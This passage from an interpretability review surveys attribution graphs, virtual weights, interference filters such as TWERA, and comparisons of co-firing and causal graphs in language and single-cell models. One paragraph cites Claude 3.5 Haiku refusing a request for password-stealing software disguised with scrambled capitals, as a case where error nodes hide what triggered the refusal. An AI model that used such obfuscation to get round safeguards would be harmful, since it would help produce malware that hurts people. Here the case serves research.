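The difference between two answers can lie in attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku says yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. The latents behind the two answers received input from broadly similar latents on the word "banana", but through different attention heads. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour was right, and another set did so when it was wrong. Swapping "yellow" for "red" in the latents that determine where these heads attend changed the answer from yes to no.

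The number of possible routes through chains of heads between two distant transcoder latents grows exponentially with the number of layers. To keep this manageable, Kamath and colleagues went back to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one head. This gave up the exact, linear treatment of the MLPs that was the reason for using transcoders. Their method explains a head's scores but not its final attention weights, which depend on the scores for all tokens. They can inspect the other tokens by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

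When the researchers froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending, others later in the model compensate. If so, experiments with frozen attention can make a latent look more important than it is when the model runs freely.

Freezing attention was still common in 2026. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes its edges as exact but notes that they omit a latent's effect on attention patterns. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also freezes the nonlinear parts of the model. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, lists attention as an important next step.

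### Influence that starts at an error node

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. The largest dictionaries trained by Ameisen and colleagues had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Two scores measure how much error nodes affect a graph. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt. The replacement score is stricter because losses multiply with each step back through the graph. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four.

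This is one reason for using cross-layer transcoders, which shorten the paths from prompt to output. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", completeness was almost the same with both kinds (0.80 and 0.78), but the replacement score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and the small open model Llama-3.2-1B.

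The share of a latent's score that an attribution graph explains can differ widely within one model. In FLUX.1 schnell, Mazur and colleagues found that latents accounted for an average of 84% of a text latent's score and error nodes for 3.5%. For image latents, the figures were 46% and 30%.

Pruning adds to the loss because the input from removed nodes also counts as error. For one acronym prompt, the default pruning reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

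Average scores are also a poor guide to unusual prompts, which transcoders reconstruct worst. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request, disguised with scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see the latents behind the refusal but could not trace what in the request had activated them.

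## Weights between latents, filtered by how often they fire together

An attribution graph explains a single prompt. To describe how two latents interact on every prompt, a researcher can use the virtual weight, the part of each edge that doesn't change with the text. In 2024 Dunefsky and colleagues separated this fixed part from the source latent's activation. In their motivating example, a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent. An intervention on one prompt can show this, but it can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish surname latent sometimes fires without activating it.

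The fixed weights are hard to interpret on their own because many of them connect latents that have no apparent relation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore combine the weights with a measure of how often the latents fire together. On this view, a map that holds for all prompts needs both the weights and the co-activation measure.

### Virtual weights and interference

The virtual weight from latent s to a later latent t is a dot product:

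V(s → t) = d(s) · e(t)

Here d(s) is the output direction of s and e(t) is the input direction of t. With cross-layer transcoders, s has a separate output direction for its own layer and for each later layer, and d(s) is the sum of those for layers before t's. If d(s) = (2, 1) and e(t) = (0.5, −0.4), the virtual weight is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and an activation of 3 in s adds 1.8 to the score of t at the same token. The weight excludes influence through attention or a third latent.

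The same calculation works for tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of a latent's input direction with every token's embedding, which gives each token's direct effect on the latent. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames. In blind tests, they used such weights, together with attributions on single prompts, to guess what randomly chosen latents do without reading the text that activates them. For one latent, they inferred a pattern of bracket, surname, year and semicolon, and guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations, which they confirmed by reading the text.

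These weights become less reliable when many latents share one residual stream. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so at most 2,304 directions in it can be at right angles to one another, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents must contain many that overlap. Two random unit vectors in that space typically have a dot product of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02, positive or negative, but the largest among a million random pairs would be about 0.1. Researchers call a virtual weight that comes from such overlap "interference" if it is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does on real text.

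Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a latent that promotes the names of games in their 18-layer model. Many led to latents that were hard to interpret or had no clear connection with games. They then sampled 1,000 latents and checked, over about 150 million tokens, which connected pairs ever fired on the same token. Most of the smallest weights joined pairs that never did, as did a significant share of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. A source latent that never fires with its target almost certainly never helps to activate it at the same token. The researchers call this only suggestive of interference, because even 150 million tokens could miss the texts where a connection matters, and a strong negative weight may be what keeps a pair from firing together.

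*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) reports the same problem in Gemma 2 2B. A latent in layer 20 fires on the word "all", but the tokens with the largest direct weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it when run through the model. On the prompt "The team completed all", its strongest inputs were the token "all", which added 8.91 to its score, and a layer-18 latent for the same word, which added 8.03. The link between the layer-18 and layer-20 latents does stand out in the weights.

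They therefore keep only the weights that are far outside the normal range for a latent, then run each candidate token through the model by itself and discard those that don't activate the latent. This removes tokens like "Penh", but it may also remove connections that depend on context. For example, a latent that fires on Python plotting code has a strong weight from an earlier latent for "plots" and "plotted", but those words alone don't activate the plotting-code latent. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from the weights whether that connection is meaningful.

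*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses the weights alone to map every channel they permit. Because of interference, such a map can't be read as a list of the interactions that occur on real text.

### Multiplying a weight by a co-firing statistic

Studying a narrow subject can avoid most of the interference. Ameisen and colleagues restricted their map to latents that fire on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, latents for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 fed latents that promote answers ending in 5. The restriction is a mild co-firing filter, because it keeps only latents that fire on the same kind of prompt.

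For text in general, they multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two latents fire. The simpler version, which Dunefsky and colleagues had already used, is the expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERA(s → t) = E[a(s) · 1(a(t) > 0)] × V(s → t)

E is the average over all tokens in a body of text, a is a latent's activation, and 1(a(t) > 0) equals 1 when t is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the average amount that s adds to t's score, counting only the tokens where t fires. Weak activations often have unrelated triggers, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens where t fires strongly. They call it the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

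TWERA(s → t) = (E[a(s) · a(t)] / E[a(t)]) × V(s → t)

Ranking the game latent's connections by TWERA put many more interpretable ones at the top of the list. Two sensible entries from the earlier list remained, another latent for names of games and one for ultimate frisbee, and many of the unrelated ones dropped out.

An invented example shows where the ranking can go wrong. Suppose t fires on 100 tokens, always with an activation of 1, and each source has an activation of 5 whenever it fires:

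| Source | Tokens shared with t | Co-firing factor | Virtual weight | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasionally triggers t | 2 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Has a common cause with t | 80 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Silences t whenever it fires | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The occasional trigger adds 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 to t's score on each of the two tokens, which is more than t's activation and could easily determine whether t fires. The source with a common cause adds only 0.1 on each of its 80 tokens, so ablating it would barely matter. It still ranks higher because 80 small contributions add up to more than two large ones. This ranking is correct for averages, but two random directions in Gemma's residual stream would have a weight of 0.02 by chance, so the top-ranked connection here could be an accidental overlap that the common cause has magnified.

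The silencing source scores zero although it has the strongest influence of the three. A TWERA map could therefore omit links like the one described earlier, which turns off the "can't answer" latents.

Ameisen and colleagues report both problems. In their model, many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, so the statistic does much more than remove large unused weights. They also write that it does not handle inhibition well. Golimblevskaia and colleagues add that the ranking is sensitive to the text used to compute it. If the occasional trigger in the example fired together with t on 40 tokens instead of 2 in another body of text, its factor would be 2 and its score 0.6, far above the others, even though the weights were the same.

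TWERA can still be a useful rough guide. A 2026 post in Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability team, ranked each latent's targets by TWERA, which helped to tell apart latents that look alike. Two such latents can fire on the same prompt but feed different later latents, so that only one of them affects the answer.

### Networks in which the right weights are known

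To judge a filter, researchers need to know which weights are interference. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) therefore trains small networks to imitate circuits chosen in advance. The simplest network compresses 100 input values into 20 numbers and is trained to recover them. Ideally, each output would depend only on the matching input, but the compression forces the network to have other weights as well.

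They define interference in two ways. One is the difference between the learned weight and the ideal one. The other is any weight that can be removed without increasing the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. When they trained the network twice from different random starting points, the real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

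In that network, the real weights are mostly the large ones. Anthropic's earlier work on a one-layer language model had found real and apparently accidental weights of the same size, so the researchers wanted a harder case. They trained a network to imitate a more complicated circuit, with 128 inputs passing through 16 dimensions, and its real and accidental weights overlapped in size.

They also compared each weight's effect on the loss with four filters that take little compute: the size of the weight, expected attribution, target-weighted expected attribution, and how often the weight has any effect. The filters looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss they kept than by what share of the real weights they found. The researchers describe all these results as very preliminary.

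Another of their experiments shows why it makes sense to filter by co-firing. They used two groups of 100 inputs and never activated both groups at once. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. Overlap between two inputs doesn't hurt a network's performance if they never occur together, so some of the network's largest weights can connect such pairs.

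*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses this kind of toy network, with 128 × 128 virtual weights, and learns a ranking of them. Testing weights one at a time ignores how they interact when several change together, so the method keeps the top k, sets the rest to zero and measures the loss for many values of k. At the best k, the pruned network had a lower loss than the original, so some of the learned weights were making it worse.

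### Effectiveness and helpfulness in a one-layer transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer that they trained on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction. Because the model has no normalisation steps, they could write every connection among tokens, positions, latents and next-token scores as a fixed weight, including the weights that determine where each attention head attends. This gave them about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

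They measure two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. It approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with the weight and without it:

effectiveness = ½ × E[Var(contributions of the weight to the next-token scores)]

The variance is taken over the model's own probabilities for the next token. If a weight w feeds the score of just one token, the formula reduces to

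effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[s² × p × (1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of that token. Suppose a source has an activation of 1. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.01% has an effectiveness of about 0.0002 whenever the source is active. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 30% has one of 0.026, about 130 times as much. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if the other parts of the model have already ruled out the token it promotes.

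Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. For example, if a weight of 2 promotes a token that has a probability of 1%, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.99 when that token comes next and lowers it by 0.009 when another token does. On balance, the weight helps only if the promoted token comes next more than about 0.4% of the time.

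Their main example is the name of the neurotransmitter ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in capitals in some paper titles. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" straight to the next-token scores promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top entries, which were all plausible endings in capitals, with "T" first and "E" second.

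Helpful and harmful virtual weights appeared across the whole range of sizes, so a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it helped. The largest weights were sensible for some latents but not for others. For example, the largest weights of a latent for Chinese text promote the first bytes of Chinese characters, but a latent that fires on the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script.

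Effectiveness separated the two groups better, though not completely. For the European latent, ranking by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, but harmful weights remained among the helpful ones. To check the pattern across the model, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights and measured the helpfulness of each over a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, the middle range mixed helpful and harmful weights, and the most effective were all helpful. In each kind of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

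Effectiveness can also capture inhibition, which TWERA misses because, like ERA, it skips every token where the target latent is off. For weights into a latent, the researchers calculate what the latent's activation would have been without the weight, including when the latent would have switched on. If an inhibitory weight lowers a latent's score by 2, to −0.5, the latent is silent. Without the weight, its score would be 1.5, and it would fire if its threshold were below that. That difference in activation counts toward the weight's effectiveness.

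This mattered for a latent that fires on line breaks in code. Its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text, but other weights that carry position through attention nearly cancelled them. Together they amounted to a roughly constant bias, so the direct weights alone could wrongly suggest that the latent counts tokens. The most effective weights were negative ones from whitespace tokens. When the surrounding text is code, the latent receives input through attention on both line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights stop it from firing on the other whitespace.

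### How many weights remain

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The trained model's loss is 3.38 nats and uniform guessing would give 8.32, so removing 70% of the weights undoes about 0.2% of the improvement from training. Removing weights in order of size increased the loss far more at every level of removal.

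The remaining 30% still comes to about 100 million weights for a very small model. Keeping only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, caused severe damage. A better measure of effectiveness would probably not help much, because many weights are useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, though many of those effects were too small to distinguish from zero. In the same sample, 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness. But 2.4% of the whole model is still 8 million weights, and keeping 99% of the helpfulness would take 13.6%. These estimates also add up effects measured one weight at a time, and the totals may not hold when many weights are removed at once.

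The researchers suspect the problem lies in the units. A model might, for example, treat all tokens in a language or part of speech alike, and a map with a separate weight for every token would then repeat the same connection thousands of times. They think a better set of units would let them discard most weights, and that removing interference alone won't produce a readable map.

For larger models, ERA and TWERA remain the practical options, because measuring the helpfulness of every weight took too much compute even here. Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness was quantitatively similar to expected attribution, which supports using ERA and TWERA to find influential weights. However, they had changed the attribution formula for this comparison to also credit weights for switching latents off, so the result doesn't show that the standard formulas handle inhibition.

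Another option is to reduce interference directly by training for fewer connections. The LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes transcoders in which each latent may depend on only a few earlier ones. The first results were moderately encouraging, but in this version the sparse transcoder relies on an ordinary one to determine which latents should be active, so it cannot replace the model's MLPs by itself.

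### When correlation in the data becomes a weight

In the word-compression network of Prieto and colleagues, overlap between directions can be useful, not just a tolerable accident as it has seemed so far. The earlier example of "December" and "Christmas" is one such case.

The clearest example is the words connected with the Beatles, which are too rare for each to have a nearly independent direction in the network. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network recovers almost none of it. In real text, which often includes the band members' surnames and other related words, the network explains more than half of the word's variance. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles".

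Co-occurrence shapes the directions themselves, as with the months. In Wikipedia text, "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August", so the correlations between the months form a cycle. The network's directions for the months form a circle in the same order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. If a passage mentions every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, which avoids a false signal.

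The mathematics is simplest for a network without a ReLU, when the data vary along no more independent directions than the network has dimensions. The interference that reaches word i is then exactly

(1 − |wᵢ|²) × fᵢ

where, as before, wᵢ is the word's direction and fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. The other words therefore supply exactly what the word's own direction leaves out. Weight decay favours this arrangement because it needs far less total squared weight. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total is 200, compared with about 10,000 if every word had a direction of full length. Real text satisfies the condition only approximately, which is why the network still needs the ReLU.

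A correlation in the training data can become a causal effect inside the network, which complicates the distinction between a common cause and an influence. "December" and "Christmas" occur together because people write about both in the same passages. Training on such passages gives the network a weight between them, which was 0.3 in the earlier example. If a researcher removes "December" from the input, the score for "Christmas" falls from 1 to 0.7. This weight is interference under only one of the two definitions from the toy model. It is interference under the first because each word in the ideal circuit depends only on itself, but not under the second, because removing it can raise the loss.

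Prieto and colleagues studied a simple autoencoder that uses the same directions for reading and writing, so their results are only indirect evidence about language models. Even in their network, the arrangement did not always hold. A version with 800 dimensions could recover the 522 most frequent words without a ReLU but needed one for 4,073 others. Similar shapes can also arise for other reasons. Networks trained on modular addition arrange the numbers in a circle, although the inputs are uncorrelated, because the networks use sines and cosines to add.

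If language models do arrange latents this way, TWERA would count some correlations twice, once in the virtual weight and again in the co-firing factor. Whether such a weight helps would also depend on the text. In the example, if we ignore the bias and the ReLU and measure loss by squared error, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.3² = 0.09 when both words are present, because "Christmas" scores 0.7 instead of 1. It lowers the loss by 0.09 when "December" appears alone, because "Christmas" scores 0 instead of 0.3. The weight therefore helps only if more than half the passages that mention "December" also mention "Christmas", which might be true of holiday recipes but not of company accounts.

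## Do co-firing graphs and causal graphs agree?

Filters such as TWERA rely on the assumption that latents that interact usually also fire together. If this were reliably true, researchers could often use co-firing counts, which take less compute, instead of ablations. Testing this requires building both kinds of graph over the same latents and comparing them edge by edge. Existing studies come close but don't quite do this. Ameisen and colleagues report a 0.72 correlation with ablations, but for influence scores rather than co-firing. Deng and colleagues ablated co-firing groups but did not test the edges inside them.

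### Ablating latents in models of cells

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) makes the most direct comparison so far, using Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained on gene activity in single cells. Geneformer reads a cell as a list of its genes ordered by activity, with each gene as a token. Geneformer's dictionaries cover the residual stream at all 18 layers, with 4,608 latents per layer and 32 active at each position.

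In Geneformer, Kendiukhov chose 30 latents at each of layers 0, 5, 11 and 15, picking those that best matched known biology. The input was 200 cells from a leukaemia cell line. For each cell and each chosen latent, Kendiukhov set the latent to zero, left the reconstruction error in place, reran the later layers and recorded how every later latent changed. The strength of an edge is

d = (average change in the target) / (standard deviation of that change across cells)

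Kendiukhov drew an edge when d, the target's mean change divided by the standard deviation of that change, was above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change had the same sign in more than 70% of cells. For example, a target that falls by 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, has d = −1.5.

The resulting graph has 52,116 edges from 120 sources to 26,338 targets. The paper's breakdown by source layer adds up to 164,872 edges, so the two totals must use different counting rules.

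In 80.1% of the edges, d is negative, meaning the target fell when the source was removed. Kendiukhov calls these edges "inhibitory", but most people would call them excitatory, because the source had been supporting the target. In the other 19.9%, removing the source raised the target, which is inhibition in the usual sense. Some of those rises may be side effects of TopK, which activates a new latent whenever another drops out.

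The co-firing graph comes from an earlier atlas of the same dictionaries, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026). It scores pairs by pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂( P(both fire) / (P(A fires) × P(B fires)) )

A PMI of 0 means that the latents fire together as often as chance predicts, and a PMI of 3 means eight times as often. For three pairs of layers in Geneformer, Kendiukhov found that 91% to 95% of the latents affected by the ablations were also targets in the co-firing graph, and concluded that each method validates the other.

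### What the overlap would be by chance

Nearly every latent in the later layer is a co-firing target, so almost any set of latents would overlap with the co-firing targets to this extent. The atlas lists how many latents are live at each layer, meaning that they fired at least once in a sample of 100,000 positions. If the causal targets were a random draw from the live latents, the overlaps would look like the last column:

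| Layers | Co-firing targets | Share of live latents | Causal targets | Also co-firing targets | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,101 | 89.6% | 1,113 | 1,008 (90.6%) | 997 |
| 5 to 11 | 4,369 | 95.0% | 996 | 944 (94.8%) | 946 |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 | 91.8% | 881 | 808 (91.7%) | 809 |

The first overlap is 11 latents above chance, well within random variation, and the other two are slightly below chance. The comparison gives no evidence that the two graphs agree or disagree, because a co-firing graph that includes nine latents in ten would overlap heavily with almost any set of latents.

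Coincidence may explain why so many latents are co-firing targets. These graphs use a sample of 500,000 positions. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 200 of them would share 0.08 positions on average. If they share just one, their PMI is log₂(1/0.08) = 3.6, above the atlas's threshold of 3 for a strong link. About 8% of such pairs would share at least one position, so a rare latent with thousands of possible partners is almost certain to get a link. The atlas describes no minimum number of shared positions to rule out such links.

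The comparison also looks only at targets. Suppose the co-firing graph links P to X and Q to Y, while the causal graph links P to Y and Q to X. The targets overlap 100%, but the graphs have no edge in common. In Kendiukhov's data no edge could have matched, because the two graphs had no source latents in common. This is puzzling, because according to the atlas, 4,604 of the 4,608 latents in layer 0 have co-firing links to layer 5, so at least 26 of the 30 layer 0 latents used as ablation sources should have had them. Presumably the comparison used only part of the co-firing graph.

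Kendiukhov noticed a similar problem elsewhere in the atlas. The atlas sorts each layer's latents into 6 to 12 co-firing modules that together cover at least 96% of them, and Kendiukhov warns that sharing a module with another latent "may be nearly unavoidable". The ablation study also compares the causal graphs of Geneformer and scGPT, with a proper baseline. Kendiukhov labelled each latent with a biological process and counted the pairs of processes linked by a causal edge in both models. There were 1,142, against about 107 when the labels were shuffled. The two causal graphs therefore resemble each other far more than expected by chance, but this comparison doesn't involve co-firing.

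In the same paper, Kendiukhov also tested the causal graph against real cells. He turned its edges into predictions about pairs of genes and checked them against an experiment in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time. Across 282,250 pairs, the predicted direction of change was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of only 0.038. The predicted targets were significantly over-represented among the genes that responded for 6.0% of the source genes, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Kendiukhov explains that the models learned which genes are active together, not which genes control which. An edge found by ablation can therefore be causal inside the model and still come from a correlation in its training data, as with "December" and "Christmas".

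### Two graphs of one biology textbook

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, build a co-firing graph and a "mechanism" graph over the same latents. They ran a biology textbook through a Gemma model, using public dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each for layers 20 and 21. To remove latents for punctuation and general textbook prose, they compared the latents' activity on this book with that on a history book and a geology book, and kept only those specific to biology.

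For the co-firing graph, a latent counts as present in a sentence if its highest activation there exceeds its own threshold. It counts as present in a paragraph or chapter if it is present in any sentence in it. Each edge is the Jaccard similarity between two latents in the same layer.

The mechanism graph runs from layer 20 to layer 21 through a transcoder with about 16,000 latents of its own. For a source latent a and a target latent b, the edge on a chosen sentence adds up, over all its tokens and all transcoder latents k,

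[a is active] × (d(a) · r(k))⁺ × t(k) × (e(b) · w(k))⁺ × [b is active]

The square brackets equal 1 or 0, and the ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. The source's output direction is d(a), and the target's input direction is e(b). Transcoder latent k has input direction r(k), output direction w(k) and activation t(k). An edge is strong if the source's output direction aligns with the input direction of an active transcoder latent, and that latent's output direction aligns with the target's input direction.

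This is closer to a filtered weight than to an intervention. It already contains a co-firing condition, because an edge requires both latents to be active on the same token. Two latents with a common cause can therefore easily get an edge. The formula also ignores how active the source is. Suppose a transcoder latent has an activation of 5. One source has an activation of 0.2 and an alignment of 0.1 with the transcoder latent's input direction, and another has an activation of 5 and an alignment of 0.9. The first contributes 0.02 to the transcoder latent's score and the second contributes 4.5, which is 225 times as much, but the formula makes the second edge only nine times as strong. The formula also leaves out inhibition because of the ⁺.

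Winnicki and colleagues describe their support scores as approximations and name edges based on attribution as the most important next step. They evaluate whether the graphs recover the book's chapters and whether the graph of a sentence is readable, but not whether the two graphs' edges match. The edges couldn't match as built, because every co-firing edge joins two latents in the same layer and every mechanism edge joins latents in different layers.

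A related test supports the idea that an easily computed score can be right on average and badly wrong in particular cases. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used features known in advance, matched each one to the latent with the most similar direction, and then ablated that latent. The test covered 22 features in a good dictionary and in a deliberately poor one. The correlation between similarity and the specificity of the ablation's effect (on a log scale) was 0.66. Pooling the two dictionaries probably raises that figure, since some of the correlation may reflect the gap between them. In the poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired when the feature appeared alone, so ablating them did nothing. The experiment matched latents to features rather than to one another, so it is only an analogy for edges.

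### Can statistics remove the common causes?

If common causes are the main reason for the false edges, it is natural to try to subtract them. Partial correlation does this for a cause C that someone has measured. It is the correlation between A and B that remains after removing what C predicts about each:

r(A, B given C) = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √( (1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²) )

In the earlier example of a common cause, A and B had a correlation of 0.81, and each had a correlation of 0.90 with C. Since 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, the partial correlation between A and B given C is zero, and the false edge disappears. If A had driven B and C had been unrelated to both, the partial correlation would have stayed at 0.81.

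Researchers seldom have C itself, though. At best the dictionary has a latent that roughly tracks it. If that latent follows C only as closely as A and B do, all three pairs have a correlation of 0.81, and the partial correlation is

(0.81 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.45

which would still look like a solid edge. If no latent tracks C, there is nothing to subtract.

A researcher can condition on every other latent in the dictionary at once. The precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix, has a zero wherever two latents have no partial correlation given all the others. A graph of its non-zero entries therefore keeps only the links that the other latents can't account for. Computing the matrix exactly is impractical for a large dictionary. A common approximation is to predict each latent's activation from the others, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and to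 connect two latents if each helps predict the other.

A preliminary experiment applied this procedure to one dictionary of about 131,000 latents for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, using 30 random samples of text and a shuffled copy of each for comparison. Of the 204,609 edges that appeared in at least one sample, about 196,000 would be expected from shuffling. Of the 57,047 that appeared in at least two, about 2,000 would be expected. Only 302 appeared in all 30. The small groups among these stable edges matched grammatical categories, including possessive pronouns and forms of "to be".

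The method was meant to find redundant and related latents, and it seems to do that. However, it doesn't remove every common cause. Latents from one dictionary can't influence each other, so if it did, the graph would be empty. The surviving edges are stable because the dependence is real, but that dependence comes from the vector that all the latents read, which the other latents describe imperfectly. The Ising couplings described earlier, which also account for the rest of the population, have the same limit.

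Conditioning can also create edges. Suppose A and B each fire on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens and are independent, so they share 100. A later latent D fires whenever at least one of them does, which is on 1,900 tokens. A and B have a correlation of 0, and each has a correlation of 0.69 with D, so

r(A, B given D) = (0 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) = −0.90

If D fires on a token and A doesn't, B must have fired. A researcher who conditions on everything in the model would therefore find a strong negative link between A and B, even though they are unrelated. The same thing happens, less visibly, when a researcher studies only the prompts on which some late latent is active.

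The order of layers in a transformer shows which latents could be effects of which, so a researcher can avoid the mistake of conditioning on effects. When asking whether a layer-5 latent influences a layer-6 latent, they can condition only on latents from layer 5 and earlier. This doesn't account for causes that the dictionary misses or tracks poorly, and correlations alone can't show how many of those there are.

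### What neuroscientists learned from the same problem

Neuroscientists make the same distinction between functional connectivity, a statistical association between the activity of two neurons or brain regions, and effective connectivity, the influence one has on the other. Neuroscientists have tried for decades to infer effective connectivity from recordings of activity, because intervening on single neurons in a living brain is hard.

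In a 2020 *Nature Neuroscience* paper, Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete studied when inferring connections from neural activity goes wrong. In networks with strong feedback between neurons, activity is highly correlated, and inference tends to find too many connections. According to the Fiete Lab's post *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), this happens even when researchers record every neuron, as long as their statistical model differs from the process that produced the activity, which in practice it always does. A second Fiete Lab post, *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), adds that the bias remains however much data they collect.

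Das and Fiete propose suppressing the network with a simple input and then recording its activity while it is far from its usual state, which should reduce the bias. Medical Xpress (2020) quotes them as saying that simple correlations on enough data of this kind could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods on ordinary recordings.

Missing variables make coupling even harder to estimate. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* concerns neurons that respond both to a stimulus and to one another. Unrecorded activity that persists over time biases the estimated coupling between the recorded neurons, especially in strongly coupled systems. Similarly, some latents in language models stay on for long stretches of text, and a dictionary may miss some of them.

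In *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons*, researchers simulated a network of 1,000 neurons and recovered its wiring from the activity alone. They misclassified fewer than 1% of the connections under ideal conditions and had a low error rate under several less ideal ones. They had the activity of all the neurons and a statistical model suited to it, which Das and Fiete think real experiments lack. Since 1,000 neurons have about a million possible connections, even a 1% error rate allows up to 10,000 mistakes.

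Language models differ from brains in ways that mostly make causal influence easier to study. A transformer running on a fixed text has no loops, so the direction of any influence between layers is known. A researcher can also silence any latent in an exact copy of a run, which no neuroscientist can do with a neuron. Researchers therefore have less reason to infer influence from activity, except where there are too many ablations to run.

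### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use the same sources and targets for both graphs. Most of the data needed for this exists for Geneformer. The follow-up study *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ablated all 4,065 layer-5 latents that fired on at least 0.1% of positions and measured the effects at layers 6, 11 and 17. This produced 1,393,850 causal edges. The atlas has co-firing links from nearly every layer-5 latent to layer 11, but Kendiukhov didn't compare the two graphs.

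The score should count edges. Precision is the share of co-firing edges that are also causal, and recall is the share of causal edges that the co-firing graph contains. The proportion of pairs on which the graphs agree is useless, because nearly all pairs have no edge in either. From layer 5 to layer 11 there are about 18.7 million possible pairs, and the ablations found 443,381 edges, or 2.4%. With that many causal edges, three imaginary co-firing graphs would score as follows:

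| Co-firing graph | Edges | Also causal | Precision | Recall | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 97.6% |
| Random | 400,000 | 9,500 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 95.6% |
| Informative | 400,000 | 120,000 | 30% | 27% | 96.8% |

The empty graph agrees with the ablations on more pairs than the informative graph does, but precision and recall rank the two correctly. A precision of 30% against 2.4% would mean that co-firing carries information about influence, although most edges in the co-firing graph would still be wrong.

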